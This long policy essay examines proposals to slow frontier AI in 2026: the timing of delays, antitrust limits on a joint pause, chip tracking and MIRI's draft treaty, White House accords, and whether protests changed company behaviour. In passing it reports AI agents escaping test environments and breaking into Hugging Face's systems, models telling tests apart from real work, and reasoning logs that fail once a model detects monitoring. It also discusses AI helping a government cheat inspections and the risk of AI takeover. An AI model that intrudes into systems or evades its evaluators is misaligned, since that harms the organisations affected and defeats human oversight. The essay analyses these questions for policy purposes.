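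When the extra time comes also matters. The AI Futures Project most wants it late in the takeoff, when moving too fast is most dangerous and AI itself can help more with alignment. Limiting research to a fixed share of computing power adds most of the time earlier, at lower levels of capability. A waiting period fits the group's aim better because it slows a company more as generations come faster. In July the group suggested a wait of about nine months.

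All these estimates are uncertain. The simulation depends heavily on how fast software is improving and on how much a cut in computing power slows research, which the modelers estimated by polling AI researchers. Their forecasts also change a lot. The December 2025 version put full automation of coding three to five years later than their previous model had. Within about three months, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the modelers, had moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, the AI Futures Project reported. A wrong date affects the runs with and without a policy alike, so it matters less here than an error about how fast AI would then improve itself, which affects the estimated delay directly.

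Critics think the group has that speed wrong. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam cites OpenAI's data on its own use of AI, where the length of task that AI could complete with 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October than such forecasts implied. If Naam is right, there is more time even without a waiting period, and a waiting period would add less to it. Other forecasters have erred in the opposite direction. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed surprised some of its own staff, and Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

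The estimates also count only time. Anthropic used its six weeks to fix thousands of security problems, and the figure of "2 to 3 days" doesn't include the value of those repairs. The modelers want to go much further than any of these measures. In July they disagreed about whether to slow development sharply right away, but by December Lifland was recommending a pause in AI research as soon as possible.

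### One or two years, or many

Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This seems to conflict with Lifland's view that getting the risk very low would take many years. Lifland does not expect AI to shorten the work much, and calls the companies' plans to use AI to speed up safety research "nebulous".

The two claims are more compatible than they sound, because a risk can fall sharply and still be far too high. The AI Futures Project used made-up numbers to show how its proposed rules would work. In its example, a full-speed takeoff had a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover, and careful regulation that still kept the United States ahead of China cut this to about 40%. Almost nobody would accept a 40% risk. The group also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, and thinks that using that year wisely would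 substantially reduce the risk.

They agree that a year would help. They disagree about how much danger would remain, which depends on what kind of problem alignment is. In November Amodei wrote that with the right choices people can make AI's risks "very small". Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and sums up Amodei's position as operational excellence plus moderate caution. Mowshowitz concedes that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. A year or two of careful engineering might be enough if the same is true of much stronger systems, but not if aligning superintelligence requires a scientific understanding that nobody has yet, because engineering will not produce that understanding in time.

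Others want much more time. The AI Futures Project's Plan A takes ten years, and MIRI's proposed treaty might last for decades. Bostrom notes that MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, though they seem to want someone to build superintelligence eventually.

### What progress would look like

Recent evidence does not favor the shorter estimate. Rodriguez argues that the two main ways of checking a model, testing it and reading its reasoning log, have both started to fail. Amodei's view would look stronger if researchers used the extra months to fix both methods, developing tests that models could not distinguish from real work and logs that stayed complete even when a model could detect that someone was reading them. It would also help if a repair made to one model still worked in the next, more capable one.

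Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism* describes a more general standard from the computer scientist Boaz Barak. Alignment and monitoring have to stay far enough ahead that misaligned AI never becomes able to endanger the world. Barak thinks they won't on the current path. By this standard, a slowdown helps only if it slows safety research less than capabilities, which depends partly on whether computing power taken from capabilities work goes to safety research.

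Predicting how a new model will fail would be a harder test. Before a training run, researchers could write down how they expect the model to misbehave and which safeguards will hold, and embedded evaluators could check these predictions against the result. Repeated correct predictions would suggest that researchers understood their models, whereas new kinds of failure in every generation would support Lifland's view. MIRI's researchers suggest a similar test as a condition for ending a halt, but it would require a record of success over several years. Nobody can build that record in one year, so by that standard Amodei's timetable is too short however well the work goes.

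Even a good record would come from models that people could still correct, so it might not apply to models they couldn't. But it would be better evidence than either side has now. Anthropic will face a small version of the question in January, when it has to decide whether it is satisfied enough to start the training run it postponed. If it publishes what it wanted to fix and what the evaluators found, outsiders could judge whether six weeks was enough to fix the problems it chose.

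## Could a joint slowdown be agreed, checked and lawful?

Several companies have made their own restraint depend on everyone else's. Anthropic wrote in June that it expected to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same, and Demis Hassabis had made a similar offer in January. If nobody can arrange or check a joint slowdown, companies can make such promises without ever having to act on them. Gary Marcus suspected something close to this when he called Anthropic's pause an option it didn't plan to take. But if a joint slowdown can be arranged and checked, the companies lose their main reason for carrying on. MIRI's treaty also depends on whether this is possible, since it asks the United States and China to stop together.

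A workable agreement wouldn't end the whole dispute. Amodei considers a stop undesirable as well as infeasible, and Karnofsky thinks some companies would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. But for many people on both sides, the remaining questions are practical ones about whether a joint slowdown would be lawful and how to check compliance.

### Why a pause might be illegal

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm, a test called the rule of reason. They condemn a few kinds "per se", meaning without considering the justification, including agreements to fix prices or limit output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) points out that companies that paused together would be rivals agreeing not to develop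 or release products. If a judge called that a limit on output, the companies' safety reasons wouldn't matter.

A safety justification might not help much under the rule of reason either. The National Society of Professional Engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers because the people at risk are mostly not parties to any transaction, although most people who drive over a bridge aren't parties to the engineering contract either. In any case, a company would risk years of litigation, and triple damages if it lost.

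The risk depends on how the companies design the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, other developers pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the models meet set safety thresholds. Felstead compares several versions:

| Version | What the companies promise | Antitrust risk |
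|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Nothing to one another; each decides for itself under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Shared auditor | Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses | Moderate, because one company's failed test still stops another's work |
| Formal agreement | Each commits to the others that it will pause | High, because it looks like a plain limit on output |

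Firm commitments, duties to notify the others, checks on compliance and penalties for cheating would help make a pause hold, but they also help to prove that an agreement exists.

On September 18, six days after Amodei's first pacing essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and doesn't allege that the safety worries are fake. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They cite Amodei's statement that certain safety talks would need a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's statement that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one as evidence of intent. Musk's reply, "Dario is right", doesn't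 clearly commit him to anything. Still, any executive who now says their company will slow down if others do has to expect the statement to be used in court.

### What a waiver would have to say

Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for one and said his company had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

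Lehane has some support on the narrow point. Antitrust authorities have previously said that companies may share information on cybersecurity, and Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law permits more joint safety work than the debate suggests. But an agreement to train less goes much further than discussing safety. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds that existing safe harbors, such as the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, offer only partial protection. Congress wrote that act for companies that want to do research together, whereas a pause is an agreement to do less research.

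Officials in Washington have criticised the request for a waiver. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, which reports that the companies approached Congress and regulators for a broad exemption.

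Even a friendly administration could offer only limited protection. A federal promise not to sue doesn't bind state attorneys general, and private plaintiffs can bring their own cases, as the four consumers did. Reliable protection would need an act of Congress. A narrow act would have to state which activities companies may limit together, such as training runs above a certain size, what starts and ends the limit, and which outsider decides. It would also have to keep prices, customers and ordinary product plans out of the discussions. Felstead wants conditions like these so that companies can't use the exemption as cover for ordinary collusion. As a smaller step, he suggests that the Justice Department and the FTC, which are already reviewing their guidance on collaboration between competitors, explain when they would judge a pause by the rule of reason.

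Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that orders developers to stop when their models cross stated thresholds. Companies that obey a law aren't conspiring, so they wouldn't need an exemption. This makes the campaigners' proposal, that governments impose the halt, legally simpler. But Felstead also thinks such a law is the solution least likely to happen soon.

### What inspectors can count

Arms control treaties have tended to restrict weapons and activities that the other side can observe. The 1963 test ban prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because they were hard to detect. The nuclear powers went on testing underground for decades. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in SALT I to freeze their numbers of strategic missile launchers, which satellites could count. They did not limit the number of warheads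 on each missile, and both countries then added more.

A large data center is AI's closest equivalent to a missile silo, because it needs a big building, a lot of electricity and thousands of specialized chips. The supply chain for those chips is also unusually narrow. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and ASML in the Netherlands makes all of the most advanced lithography machines used in chip factories. Scher and colleagues, who wrote MIRI's draft treaty, therefore think governments could track most new chips from the factory onward, though China's own chip industry would complicate this.

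Finding existing chips is harder. The table combines Scher and colleagues' judgments about detection with training times based on the chip speed they assume. MIRI's limit is 10^24 operations, and 10^26 is ten times the limit in PauseAI's 2024 proposal.

| H100 chips in one cluster | Could governments find it? | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easily | 3 hours | 12 days |
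| 10,000 | Probably | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | With difficulty | 4 months | 32 years |

A cluster small enough to escape notice could exceed MIRI's limit in under two weeks, but would take years to complete a training run a hundred times larger. So inspectors could enforce a limit near today's frontier much more reliably than the low limit MIRI prefers. But a high limit would protect less each year as algorithms improved.

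Once inspectors have found a data center, they have to work out what its chips are doing. Training a model needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so inspectors could allow only slow connections. They could also install tamper-proof cameras, measure power and heat, and rerun some of the declared jobs to see whether the results match. Chips that could report securely on their own use would be better still, but Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that these needed two to five more years of development.

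Better algorithms get more out of each chip the inspectors have counted, much as extra warheads get more out of each missile. Satellites cannot detect a new training method, and researchers can test many of their ideas in small experiments.

The speed of self-improvement is even harder to observe, because much of it now comes from finished models doing research. Scher and colleagues wrote that checking whether someone is training a new model is much easier than checking that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work. This didn't worry them much in August 2025, when models seemed unable to speed up AI research significantly. By November 2026, METR was attributing most of the acceleration at Anthropic to the company's own use of AI. From outside, a data center full of AI agents improving their successors probably looks much like one answering customers' questions.

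That complicates both Amodei's waiting period and Lifland's cap on research computing, since inspectors would first have to work out which jobs were research. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also warns that it may be very difficult to build checks that can withstand highly capable AI, which a government could use to help it cheat.

### What embedded evaluators could confirm

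Evaluators working inside a company could check things that satellites can't detect. Besides checking whether Anthropic's postponed run has started, they could read the records of which jobs ran on which chips and look for signs that a new model had worked on its successor during the 14-day wait. Such a permanent presence has a precedent in the two resident inspectors that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at every commercial nuclear plant. But those inspectors have legal authority, as do the bank supervisors in Amodei's comparison.

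Evaluators would miss work that wasn't in the records they could read, or that ran on computers they didn't know about. They would often have to use their judgment, for instance when an alignment project also made a model more useful. Anthropic's evaluators couldn't tell it whether Google had slowed down unless Google also had evaluators and let them report.

If one organization had staff in every company, it could tell each company that the others had complied without revealing how anyone trains models. This would resemble the shared auditor in Felstead's comparison, so it might also be easier to defend in court than a direct agreement. But it would rely heavily on one evaluator, and David Sacks already disputes the independence of METR, the most likely candidate.

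The arrangement would be much harder to extend to China. A foreigner with an employee's access to a country's best AI company would look a lot like a spy to that country's government. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could wait outside certain former missile plants and weigh or scan large vehicles as they left, but couldn't go in. This worked because missiles are big, but checks at the exit couldn't detect a training method that someone had memorised.

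### Enforcing a treaty between rivals

MIRI's draft treaty would give each country 120 days to register every cluster above the size limit, with its location, the number of chips and, where possible, their serial numbers. Governments would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction. If inspectors couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

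The draft also treats any unauthorized AI development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a country that exceeded the limits couldn't defend itself by claiming a harmless purpose. Other members would respond first with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project. Gathering the chips into known facilities would also make them easier to disable.

The treaty is weakest against cheating by the United States or China. The two countries would form its executive council, which approves inspections of suspicious sites and takes new decisions only by consensus, so either could apparently hold up an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues expect each to keep checking on the other through its own intelligence services, and ultimately each would have to rely on its own threats. A coalition led by both could put heavy pressure on a smaller country,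 but neither has an obvious way to force the other to comply.

Governments might also have little time to react if a country walked out. The draft lets countries keep their chips so that people can go on using existing AI, so a country that left could quickly begin a large training run. Scher and colleagues say that dismantling the chips and the factories might stretch the time needed to start one to a decade or more, but they judged the drawbacks too great. They would also accept more limited physical access at military and intelligence sites because governments would otherwise refuse to sign, though a government that wanted to hide a project would probably put it there.

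Suspicion alone could also damage a treaty, because leaders who believed that a rival had a secret project would have to choose between staying in and leaving to race. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has survived even though India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining it and North Korea did so after leaving. Most observers still credit it with keeping the number of nuclear states down. Scher and colleagues answer that even one unauthorized superintelligence would be too many. A temporary slowdown could tolerate more cheating than a ban, provided that nobody could gain a decisive lead before the others noticed.

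### What governments have agreed so far

The US government has asked for checks on AI but not a slowdown. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order inviting companies to submit their most powerful models for testing up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. The order explicitly creates no mandatory licensing, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

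The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and SpaceX and the president of OpenAI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company promised four layers of oversight: internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord isn't legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding".

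The companies agreed on dates with the administration's AI task force on December 3, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

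The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. It also names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so six auditors could examine six companies in six different ways. That would make it hard for any company to use the results as proof that its rivals were holding back.

The accord doesn't require any company to slow down. The auditors are meant to judge whether a company's controls work as intended, and a company developing AI at full speed could pass. The main duties in the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois concern transparency and audits, and don't require a slowdown either. A state that tried to impose one could expect a federal challenge. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, according to FedScoop's *Trump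 signs executive order curbing state regulation of AI*.

The accord might still make a later agreement easier. Its signatories promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. Ferguson, who was suspicious of an antitrust exemption, is a vice chair of the task force that met them in December. His presence doesn't protect the companies from a lawsuit, but it gives them a chance to find out what the FTC would tolerate.

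So far, the United States and China have agreed to talk about AI. In Beijing in May, Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue on the subject. Bessent then spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September, when Xi visited Washington, the two governments scheduled talks for November and announced a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what each side would have to disclose, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Bessent has said that later discussions could cover AI agents that nobody can control, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*.

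Neither government has committed to limits on training or to inspections. An emergency hotline can come shortly before a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on theirs in June 1963 and signed the test ban that August, but they had been negotiating over nuclear tests since 1958.

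## Has pressure for a pause changed what companies do?

Campaigners have not won a pause from any government, but they may have changed how the companies behave. According to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a study of protests against AI systems, the 2023 letter "catalyzed discussions on regulation and safety auditing standards".

Pressure for a pause could work in four ways. A radical demand may make a milder one look reasonable. Worried staff may push for changes from inside. Companies may restrain themselves to head off a stricter law. Or executives may start talking about the danger in public, which makes it awkward for them to carry on as before. The events of 2026 give some support to each. But Anthropic and OpenAI would have had a reason to slow down even without any protests, because their models had got out of test environments and into other organizations' systems.

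### Radical demands and mild ones

Sociologists call it a positive radical flank effect when a radical group makes the moderates in its movement more popular. The effect can also be negative, if people come to see the moderates as extremists too. There seem to be no experiments on AI protest, so the best evidence comes from campaigns about animals and the climate.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people in total. Participants read about one campaign group and then about a second, moderate one. The researchers varied the first group's demands and tactics but kept the description of the second group the same. In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within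 a year. Its members either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

Participants then rated their support for the second group. Higher numbers mean more support, and the two experiments used different scales.

| The first group | Support for the moderate animal group | Support for the moderate climate group |
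|---|---|---|
| Peaceful tactics, moderate demands | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Peaceful tactics, radical demands | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical tactics, moderate demands | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical tactics, radical demands | 5.17 | 72.8 |

In both experiments, one group's radical tactics raised support for a more moderate group by about a seventh of a standard deviation, which is a small effect. Participants saw the moderates as less extreme, and identified with them more, when the other group threw stones. Radical demands had no effect on support for the moderates that the researchers could distinguish from chance. The other group lost support whenever its tactics or demands were radical.

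This is a problem for the theory that calling for a halt makes milder rules acceptable. PauseAI and MIRI combine radical demands with peaceful tactics, so they belong in the second row of the table. Only Stop AI, whose members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, has used tactics close to those that had an effect.

Other researchers have not found the effect consistently. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* describes the largest of these experiments, in which 8,001 people in France read about a peaceful march, an occupied office building, blocked public transport or damaged infrastructure. The more extreme the protest, the more support fell for the group, for joining the climate movement and for policies such as a carbon tax. Support for a more moderate climate group did not rise. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports two experiments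 with different results. A radical flank increased support for the moderates in a British study of 485 people, but reduced support for the radicals in an American study of 455.

Some evidence also comes from a real campaign. In November 2022, the British group Just Stop Oil blocked the M25, the motorway around London, for a week. Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and tended to rise more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. But a UN climate summit began the day before the blockade and probably affected the answers too. Becoming more aware of Just Stop Oil did not make people more favorable to climate policies, and people who were already skeptical may have become slightly more so.

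These findings may not apply well to AI. Participants in the experiments read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which Simpson and colleagues thought made a positive effect more likely. By the end of Just Stop Oil's blockade, 92% of British adults said they had heard of the group, and no AI campaign group is nearly as well known. The studies also measured public opinion, but a few executives decide what an AI company trains. An older study of donations is closer to those executives' situation. According to Social Change Lab, the sociologist Herbert Haines found in 1984 that white donors gave more to moderate civil rights organizations in the 1960s once more radical ones were active.

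In Washington, the demand for a halt seems to have both helped and hurt more moderate proposals. The day after Amodei's September essay, Berkowitz called Sanders's plan the "more extreme alternative" to what the companies were offering, and the companies' plan does look mild beside a ban on superintelligence. But House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies that wanted to slow down should do so without being told, and that "we cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI", according to WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). Most of the proposals before Congress were much weaker than a moratorium. Simpson and colleagues expected that opponents could weaken any benefit to moderates by persuading the public that moderates and radicals are the same. Mowshowitz saw critics do something like this in July, when they treated the staff letter's request for tools to slow AI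 as a call to slow it immediately.

### Marches and hunger strikes

Protests aimed directly at the companies have achieved little. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, one of Stop AI's founders, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco. According to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, he demanded that Anthropic pause work on AGI until safety and regulatory structures were in place. Anthropic did not pause, and five months later it dropped its promise to pause.

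A hunger striker outside Google DeepMind's London office asked for less. He wanted Demis Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would halt frontier development if all the other major companies agreed to. In January 2026, Hassabis expressed conditional support for a pause. This is the closest a company leader has come to meeting a protester's demand, though he did not promise that Google would stop. There is no evidence that the hunger strike influenced him. A company gives up little by promising to pause if all its rivals do, as long as they aren't expected to agree.

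*Go mobilize lessons from GM protests for pausing AI*, which compares AI protests with the campaigns against genetically modified crops, predicted that campaigns would probably fail to stop AI developers. AI developers care less about short-term profit than the biotech firms did, so bad publicity hurts them less. But small AI protests had attracted far more media coverage than expected for their size, as the early protests against modified crops had.

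Protesters have done better when they opposed a specific project that someone had the power to cancel. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* gives two examples. In June 2018, after employees objected to Project Maven, which used Google's AI to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon, Google said it would not renew the contract. It then published principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons. In October 2024, under heavy public pressure, the town board of Peculiar, Missouri, removed data centers from its list of permitted land uses, which ended a planned project. Such successes may not last. Google removed its pledge on weapons in 2025, and it has kept a large cloud contract with the Israeli government despite years of protest by staff and outsiders.

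A halt to frontier AI is a much bigger demand, and no one company or town board can grant it.

### What the staff did

The staff letter of July 2026 is better evidence that outsiders can influence the companies. The Decoder reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize it. According to Mowshowitz, about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and DeepMind, based on workforce sizes from LinkedIn. Stan (2026) notes in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the letter.

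But neither the nonprofits nor the letter asked for a pause. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. The letter shows that moderate campaigners can help worried employees act together. It is much less clear whether the groups demanding a halt made those employees more worried.

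Many of the employees were already worried. Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on supervising advanced AI, wrote in September that concern tends to rise with seniority inside AI companies, according to International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026). Senior researchers' concern presumably came more from working with their models than from protesters.

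Marks was responding to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic on September 8. Coxon had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026).

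Coxon went further than the staff letter. He wrote that warnings like the Hugging Face attack had made it more feasible for American companies to agree on the pace of development. Preventing a global race might also require costly steps, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable, according to Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. Such a ban is close to what PauseAI wants.

Lawmakers responded within a day. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, read the whole thread and called it "highly concerning". Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, used it to argue for a bipartisan "AI Kill Switch" bill. By September 11, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) had quoted a House Democrat who wanted Congress to "act with urgency". Amodei published his essay the next day. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*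 also describes Coxon setting off the alarm and Amodei following.

Coxon's resignation, four days before Amodei's essay, may well have affected when the essay appeared and how forcefully Amodei put it. But the companies had already begun to move, with Anthropic's June proposal and OpenAI's August halt in training. The essay also ran to nearly 4,000 words and announced that evaluators would come to work inside Anthropic, which is a lot to arrange in four days, so Anthropic probably had such a plan before Coxon left.

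Staff also failed to stop Anthropic from abandoning its promise to pause in February.

### The threat of a harsher law

Berkowitz thought that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid "a crackdown that's not on its terms". The midterm elections were 51 days away, and legislators had noticed that they could win votes by being tough on AI. On this reading, the companies offered voluntary restraint to keep Congress from imposing something worse.

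The pressure on Congress came from both parties. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. Steve Bannon, who advises Trump, spoke at the same Washington event as Sanders, and both called for restrictions on AI. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI.

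The Straits Times reported, however, that no bill was close to becoming law, and the House had four working days left before its members went home to campaign. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. According to WYSO, Democrats expected to control at least one chamber from January and seemed ready to wait. If the companies feared a law, they feared one that a later Congress might pass.

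The nonbinding White House accord and the weak bill that Anthropic was promoting in October both fit this explanation. But an executive who only wanted to escape regulation would be unlikely to propose, as Amodei did in November, that public examiners be able to block a model's training. His proposal went well beyond anything Congress seemed about to pass. He may have hoped to write the rules before someone else did, or meant what he wrote, or both, and his essay would have been much the same in each case.

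The threat of a law also doesn't explain why the companies behaved so differently, since all four faced the same Congress. Anthropic and OpenAI delayed training, while Google announced no comparable halt and Meta was speeding up. The two that delayed were the two whose models had drawn attention that summer by getting into other organizations' systems.

### A new vocabulary

Executives now talk differently about a slowdown. Musk had pointedly stayed out of the industry's earlier calls for one, as Berkowitz notes, but he endorsed Amodei's essay within an hour of its publication. That evening Hassabis wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward", but that the details needed work. In 2023 no leading developer supported a slowdown of any kind.

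Campaigners can claim only part of the credit for the new language, because the companies chose words that set them apart from the campaigns. Mowshowitz thinks it was clever for the staff letter to use the word "pacing" instead of pause, slowdown or shutdown. More people could sign a letter that used a word with no history in the debate, but "pacing" is also a smaller commitment. In September, Amodei assured readers that "progress will still seem fast" (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*).

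Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully to sound reasonable in the press, while admitting their fears in private. If so, in September they were mostly saying publicly what they already believed. Campaigners may have made it safer for them to speak, which is useful but a smaller achievement than changing their minds.

Public statements can also cause problems later for the people who made them, as Sanders's letter and the antitrust suit show. Yet Anthropic withdrew its best-known promise with little immediate penalty, so public statements bind a company only if someone can penalize it for going back on them.

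### Why incidents persuaded more people than campaigns did

Public support has not been enough to win campaigners a pause. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that 59% of 2,407 Americans surveyed by the research group Rethink Priorities in 2023 supported the call for a pause, but notes that the respondents were paid online volunteers and that the group did not release demographic data with its report. Roussel and colleagues cite a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64% said that superhuman AI should not be built until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be built. The institute was campaigning for such a rule, and its framing of the question may have raised that figure.

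Politicians could ignore these majorities at little political risk, because agreeing with a pollster is easy and few people choose a candidate based on AI policy. In September 2026 Sanders said a recent poll showed that Americans "overwhelmingly" wanted both a ban on superintelligence and a pause, but most of Congress still favored neither.

Focus groups suggest that an account of a real incident persuades people more than warnings from well-known figures. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) first tested a script that cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which participants took for conjecture. The second round replaced the warnings with a simple account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, many were horrified, and the new script was much more persuasive. The result needs some caution, because focus groups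 are small and these were meant to find messages that would build support for regulation. But it agrees with Amodei's account, in which the Hugging Face incident was a reason to slow down and campaigning was not.

An executive has little reason to credit protesters, so his silence about them doesn't prove that they had no influence. The timing is stronger evidence against their influence. Campaigners had been demanding a pause for almost three years when Anthropic dropped its promise to make one. Its first training delay came only after models had started breaking into computer systems, and even then the releases continued.

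The campaigns might still have shaped what happened after the incident. *Go mobilize lessons from GM protests for pausing AI* argued that "trigger events" were crucial in turning Europe against genetically modified crops, and asked whether AI would have any. It also named a lack of political allies as the main thing holding AI protests back. By the time the agents escaped, the campaigners had a few allies. Sanders and ControlAI had proposals ready, MIRI had drafted a treaty, and reporters knew whom to call. Without the campaigners and their allies, lawmakers might have treated the break-in as an ordinary security failure, but OpenAI would still have had to stop its training and repair its systems.

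### The example of one developer

Anthropic's "race to the top" is a rival explanation of how norms spread, and the evidence for it is quite good. Since Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, 11 other companies have adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund. Anthropic reports that some have also built similar filters to the ones it developed against biological weapons to meet its own policy. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act all require developers to have such frameworks. Anthropic says it set out to achieve this.

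A company can respond very quickly to another company's example. Altman promised embedded evaluators within hours of Amodei's announcement, whereas three years of protests had not led OpenAI to promise anything so specific.

But others besides Anthropic helped the frameworks spread. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks and would not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below set limits. Many of the 11 companies may have been acting more to keep that promise than to imitate a rival. Encode and others then campaigned for the state laws.

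The 2023 letter may also have played a part. Anthropic's policy, with its conditional pause, appeared about six months later. The letter's radical demand seems to have made a milder one more acceptable to experts and officials, though not to the general public. Nobody can say whether companies would have written such policies without the letter, since many of the people involved had already worried about AI for years.

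The practice that spread, publishing plans, is also the least demanding. The laws require companies to publish plans but don't make anyone stop, and Anthropic has dropped its own promise to stop. If other companies now weaken their policies too, as Williams and Freund fear, Anthropic's example will have encouraged companies first to adopt such policies and then to weaken them. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period will be a harder test of the theory, because a company that copies it has to slow down somewhat.

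### What the campaigns cost

The French experiment found that extreme protests made people less willing to support climate policy, which is the result that should worry campaigners most. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff similarly found that extreme protests made people identify less with the cause, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Their six experiments covered movements that included animal rights and opposition to abortion and to Donald Trump.

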